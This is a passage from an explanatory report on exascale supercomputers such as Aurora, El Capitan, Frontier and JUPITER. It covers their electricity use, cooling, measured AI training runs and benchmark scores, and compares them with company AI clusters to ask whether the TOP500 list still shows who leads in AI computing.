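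Aurora's accelerators also run well below their maximum clock speed, and The Next Platform supposes that heat is the reason. This slows the machine but probably isn't why it is inefficient, because processors usually do more work per watt at lower clock speeds. More likely, the chip needed more power to run at full speed than the node's limit allowed.

Aurora still draws less power than some expected. In 2021, The Next Platform estimated its draw at around 60 MW. Its 10,624 nodes would together draw 42.5 MW at their sustained limit of 4 kW each, not counting the network and storage.

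### Running costs

If El Capitan ran at its benchmark power of 29.7 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 260 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $26 million a year, or $156 million over six years, about a quarter of the price of the machine. Each one-cent change in the electricity price would change the annual cost by $2.6 million.

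The real figure should be lower, because few programs keep every processor as busy as HPL does, and no machine runs at full load all year. The hardware can briefly draw more than the benchmark figure. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives a peak of 34.8 MW, and *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), in the laboratory's magazine Science & Technology Review, gives 35 MW. But the benchmark figure is a reasonable upper bound on average power over a year.

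Before JUPITER was complete, its planners calculated that it would draw 9 to 11 MW in normal operation and a maximum of 17 MW, according to Schöne. The benchmark run drew 15.8 MW, so normal use would be 57% to 70% of that. If the same percentages held for El Capitan, it would use about 150 to 180 GWh a year.

At 9 to 11 MW, JUPITER itself would use 79 to 96 GWh a year, which would cost €16 million to €19 million at an illustrative price of 20 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. The €227 million left after the supplier contract is €38 million a year over six years, so electricity could take up to half of it.

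### Cooling and waste heat

Nearly all the electricity a supercomputer uses turns into heat. Livermore's upgraded cooling system can absorb enough heat to melt 28,000 tons of ice a day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NNSA Completes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Exascale Computing Facility Modernization Project*. That is about 98 MW, somewhat more than the centre's whole electricity supply.

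Livermore's descriptions differ on whether El Capitan's cooling system uses chillers, the refrigeration units that many data centres need. *Science & Technology Review* reports that the water flows without them, but a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory web page lists them among the equipment that removes El Capitan's heat, along with cooling towers, pumps and heat exchangers. The chillers may serve as a backup or cool other parts of the centre.

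JUPITER needs no refrigeration because warm water cools it. The water enters at 36 °C and leaves at 43 °C, so outside air can cool it again for most of the year. Because the water warms by only seven degrees, the pumps have to move about 540 litres per second to carry away the heat of the benchmark run.

The 43 °C water is also warm enough to heat buildings. Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer* (2025) announced that JUPITER would join the Jülich campus heating network. heise online's *Jülich supercomputer Jupiter starts trial operation* reports that workers had laid the pipes by the time trial operation began. But according to Schöne, rooftop coolers were still releasing the heat into the air at the inauguration in September 2025. Reusing the heat would save fuel elsewhere on the campus but wouldn't change JUPITER's efficiency score of 63.3 gigaflops per watt, which counts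 only the electricity the machine draws.

JUPITER's electricity comes from renewable sources under Jülich's contract with its supplier. The grid operator, Westnetz, had to strengthen the connection to the campus by replacing two 40-megavolt-ampere transformers with two rated at 60 to 80. Each new transformer can carry JUPITER's full load several times over.

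## What AI work the machines were built for and have done

Training an AI model and running HPL both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, but training uses lower precision, with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. An accelerator with circuits for both precisions can run simulations and AI, and the planners of these machines counted on that. Aurora and Frontier have the fullest public records of AI work.

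### Aurora

Argonne treats simulation, data science and machine learning as three equal "pillars", and Allen and colleagues write that the aim of supporting all three influenced many of Aurora's design goals. They measured about 420 teraflop/s per accelerator in 16-bit arithmetic, 14 times the speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

Simulation still had the largest share of the early projects. Of the 19 teams that prepared programs for Aurora before it opened, nine worked on simulation, five on data and five on learning. In its first months of general use, the machine served 47 projects from the Energy Department's two main allocation programmes. Allen and colleagues list the software each project uses. Thirteen use AI frameworks such as PyTorch, and several of those combine them with ordinary simulation code. One of the thirteen is AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to build language models for science.

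The same paper compares Aurora with machines of about 20 petaflop/s on four machine-learning benchmarks, again with a target of a fifty-fold gain. Three met the target: the language model BERT (70 times), the particle-physics program CosmicTagger (125) and the cancer-research program CANDLE Uno (130). ResNet-50, which classifies images, reached 42. Some of these figures measure many small jobs running side by side. CANDLE Uno ran as 48 separate copies on each node, about 490,000 in all, and each ResNet-50 model used only 171 nodes. Running jobs this way suits a team that wants to try thousands of settings, but it doesn't show that Aurora can train one very large model.

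The weather model AERIS gives better evidence of that. In *AERIS*, Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. AERIS is a diffusion model. It learns to turn random noise into a plausible change in the atmosphere over the next 6 or 24 hours, given the atmosphere's current state. Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeated runs show the range of possible weather. The training data cover 1979 to 2018 on a global grid with points about 30 kilometres apart.

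The main difficulty was memory. The team wanted the model to work on every grid point, and a single global map at that resolution produces too much intermediate data for one accelerator. AERIS processes the map in small windows, so the team spread the windows across nodes. The team also put successive layers of the network on different nodes. One copy of the 40-billion-parameter model took up 720 nodes, and 14 copies filled 10,080, or 95% of Aurora.

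This run sustained 10.21 exaflop/s, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, or 38% of the peak of the accelerators it used. The measurement includes the time spent loading data and combining results between copies of the model. Hatanpää and colleagues calculate that complete training on three million samples would take about 15 hours at this speed, which comes to roughly 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The 80-billion-parameter model reached only 24% of peak, at 5.27 exaflop/s on 8,320 nodes.

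In tests on the weather of 2020, AERIS beat the conventional physics-based ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It was competitive with GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind. Its forecasts remained stable for 90 days, whereas GenCast's become unstable after about two weeks at this resolution. A single test year is a small sample for rare events such as hurricanes.

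### Frontier

The best-documented language-model work on Frontier, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023), measured training speed for models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters. The accelerators ran at 38%, 36% and 32% of their 16-bit peak, respectively. The largest model ran for only ten iterations, and the team did not try to train any of the three to completion.

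A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training. Each of Frontier's accelerators has two halves, which programs treat as separate processors with 64 gigabytes each. One copy of the model therefore needs at least 219 halves, and the team used 512. They split each layer's matrices among the eight halves in a node, where the links are fastest, and split the layers into 64 stages on different nodes.

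Data pass through the stages in sequence, so the later stages are idle at the start of each batch and the earlier ones are idle at the end. Larger batches keep all the stages busy for longer, so they waste a smaller share of the time.

Software was the other obstacle, because the standard training programs from Nvidia and Microsoft assumed Nvidia hardware. Dash and colleagues had to convert code and work with AMD to replace some libraries. They showed that language-model training could run well on AMD accelerators, which few groups had attempted at this scale in 2023. But their largest run used 3,072 accelerator halves, or 384 nodes, only 4% of Frontier.

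Oak Ridge has also used Frontier for weather models. Hatanpää and colleagues report that its ORBIT model reached 113 billion parameters and ran at up to 1.6 exaflop/s. In 2025 they trained a 26-billion-parameter version of AERIS on LUMI, a Finnish machine with the same accelerators as Frontier. It ran at 35% of the theoretical maximum speed on 1,008 nodes. Two quite different kinds of model, trained two years apart, have therefore run at about a third of this chip's theoretical speed.

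### El Capitan and JUPITER

El Capitan's main purpose is simulation for the US nuclear stockpile. Most of that work is classified, so outsiders cannot check how much of the machine's time goes to AI or what the models are used for. Its peak 16-bit performance, a measure of its capacity for AI, is about 44 exaflop/s, three times Frontier's.

In March 2025, EuroHPC JU chose Jülich to host the JUPITER AI Factory, which offers European companies and researchers computing time and help with developing models. JUPITER's hardware suits this work because its roughly 23,600 accelerators belong to the same Nvidia generation as the H100, the chip many companies bought for AI training in 2023 and 2024. Each accelerator has a 16-bit peak of about 990 teraflop/s, which gives a combined peak of 23 exaflop/s. JUPITER ranks last of the five exascale machines on HPL, but its 16-bit peak is well above those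 of Frontier and LineShine.

### What HPL-MxP adds

The HPL-MxP benchmark does most of its arithmetic in low precision and then corrects the answer. Its scores are many times higher than HPL's. On Aurora, the elimination stage, which is nearly all of the work, used a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and only the corrections used 64-bit numbers. The score therefore depends mainly on the fast low-precision circuits.

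TOP500 published the scores below in June 2026, and the top three were the same in November, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). JUPITER's score must lie between 3.3 and 7.92 exaflop/s, because insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) placed it fourth in November 2025, ahead of a SoftBank machine with 3.3, and LineShine then took fourth place with 7.92. The 16-bit peaks are estimates based on the number of processors and their rated speeds, except El Capitan's, which comes from a comparison discussed below.

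| System | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP divided by HPL | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP as share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 44 | 38% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 29 | 40% |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 79% |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| JUPITER | 1.000 | 3.3 to 7.9 | 3.3 to 7.9 | 23 | 14% to 34% |

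The machines' ranking varies greatly between columns. LineShine is first on HPL and last in 16-bit peak. El Capitan has three times Frontier's 16-bit peak but only one and a half times its HPL-MxP score, so Frontier's score represents a much larger share of its peak.

HPL-MxP is closer to AI than HPL is, but it doesn't measure training. It solves a single enormous problem to 64-bit accuracy, while training repeats a much smaller calculation many thousands of times. After each batch, the copies of the model have to combine their results before any can continue, and the processors also wait for data and for one another.

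These interruptions slow some programs and machines more than others. Each of Frontier's accelerators delivered about 300 teraflop/s in HPL-MxP and 122 in the trillion-parameter test of Dash and colleagues, or about 40% of its HPL-MxP speed. An Aurora node delivered 1.23 petaflop/s in HPL-MxP and 1.01 when training AERIS, or 83%. Aurora and Frontier have almost the same HPL-MxP score, so those scores would be a poor guide to how fast these two programs ran. The comparison is rough, because a weather model and a language model make different demands and the Frontier study is two years older.

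### A large training run on Frontier

The measured speeds allow an estimate of how long Frontier would need to train a large language model. Take a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each of Frontier's accelerators has a 16-bit peak of 383 teraflop/s. With 37,888 of them at 32% of peak, the time is

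$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{37{,}888 \times 3.83 \times 10^{14} \times 0.32} \approx 2.15 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 25 days. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. Dash and colleagues used it to estimate that a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the same speed, that would take Frontier about ten months.

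Both estimates are optimistic because they apply an efficiency measured on 4% of the machine to all of it. To keep the assembly line full, Dash and colleagues used batches of 1,600 text sequences for each copy of the model. All of Frontier could hold 148 copies, which would require nearly 237,000 sequences per batch. The largest batch they knew of for an open language model was about 8,000, and training can fail to converge if batches are too large. Smaller batches would leave more accelerators idle. AERIS avoided a similar limit by spreading each sample over many nodes, so it needed a batch of only 1,960 for nearly all of Aurora. However, its method relies on a model that processes its data in windows.

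Hardware failures would add more time. At the failure rate that Graziani and colleagues estimate for Frontier, a job of this size would have more than 100 node failures in 25 days and would have to restart from a saved state after each one.

The bigger obstacle is that Frontier is a shared machine. Laboratories award time to scientific projects through competitions, and training one model on the whole machine for a month would keep everyone else off it. If Aurora's 47 projects split a year equally, each would get about eight days on the whole machine, and a 25-day run would use up about three shares. LUMI's standard queue accepts jobs of up to 1,024 nodes, about a third of its accelerator nodes, and Hatanpää and colleagues had to shrink their model to fit.

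The competitions do encourage large jobs. To qualify for Aurora, early projects had to show that their programs could run on at least 2,000 nodes. A team can show this in a short run, whereas a company that owns a cluster can use it for one model for months.

### Company clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare public machines with company ones. They searched company announcements, news and TOP500 entries for systems that could train large AI models, and included those that started with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They measured a system's performance as the total advertised 16-bit peak of its chips.

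In their data, Frontier was the most powerful known AI supercomputer in both June 2022 and June 2023. A Meta cluster had passed it by June 2024. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has 200,000 Nvidia chips. Its 16-bit peak was 198 exaflop/s, and El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22% of that. If Colossus ran at 32% of its peak, as assumed for Frontier, it would finish the run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 44 hours.

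Spending explains most of the gap. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion, more than ten times the price of El Capitan. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public systems. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership make up the rest.

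The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so any single percentage is uncertain. There is little doubt that the shift is toward private systems. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private and the real shift is probably larger than the measured one.

Epoch AI, a research group that helped produce the dataset, more recently estimated that five American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, as Открытые системы reports. That left at most 29% for everyone else, including every government. The estimate isn't a direct update of the 80%, because it covers five owners and all their AI chips.

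### Does the TOP500 still show who leads?

Hardly any of these clusters appear on the TOP500. Submission is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to take part. Running HPL takes up engineers and machines that could be training models or serving customers, and competitors would learn from a published score how large a cluster is. Microsoft, whose Eagle ranks seventh, and SoftBank have nevertheless submitted results.

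Including the missing clusters might change even the HPL ranking. JUPITER scored about 42 teraflop/s per accelerator, and Colossus used chips of the same generation. At that rate, 200,000 of those chips would score about 8.5 exaflop/s, nearly four times LineShine's result. A larger machine would probably lose some efficiency, and a network built for AI might suit HPL less well, but Colossus would still lead the list at a third of that speed.

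The TOP500 probably no longer shows who leads in AI computing, because it leaves out most of the largest clusters and ranks the rest on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training rarely uses. For example, China's LineShine took first place in June 2026, but its 16-bit peak is about an eighteenth of what Colossus had fifteen months earlier. Pilz and colleagues estimated that China had about 15% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, compared with 75% for the United States.

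The usual reply is that the list was not designed for this purpose. It began in 1993 as a way to follow trends in scientific computing, when AI training was hardly part of that field. The Next Platform calls it an important dataset that "by no means encapsulates the entire HPC [high-performance computing] market".

This is a fair defence of the list, but not of people who cite it as a ranking of national strength in AI. That mistake did less harm in June 2022 and June 2023, because Frontier led both the TOP500 and the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. The organisers said in November 2026 that supercomputers were moving towards "AI factories", according to Открытые системы.

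The US Energy Department is moving in the same direction with Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge and the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI. Lux went into service in November 2026 for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Lux entered the list in 14th place, with an HPL score less than a quarter of El Capitan's. It could rank quite differently on AI training speed, because its AMD MI355X accelerators are two generations newer than Frontier's.
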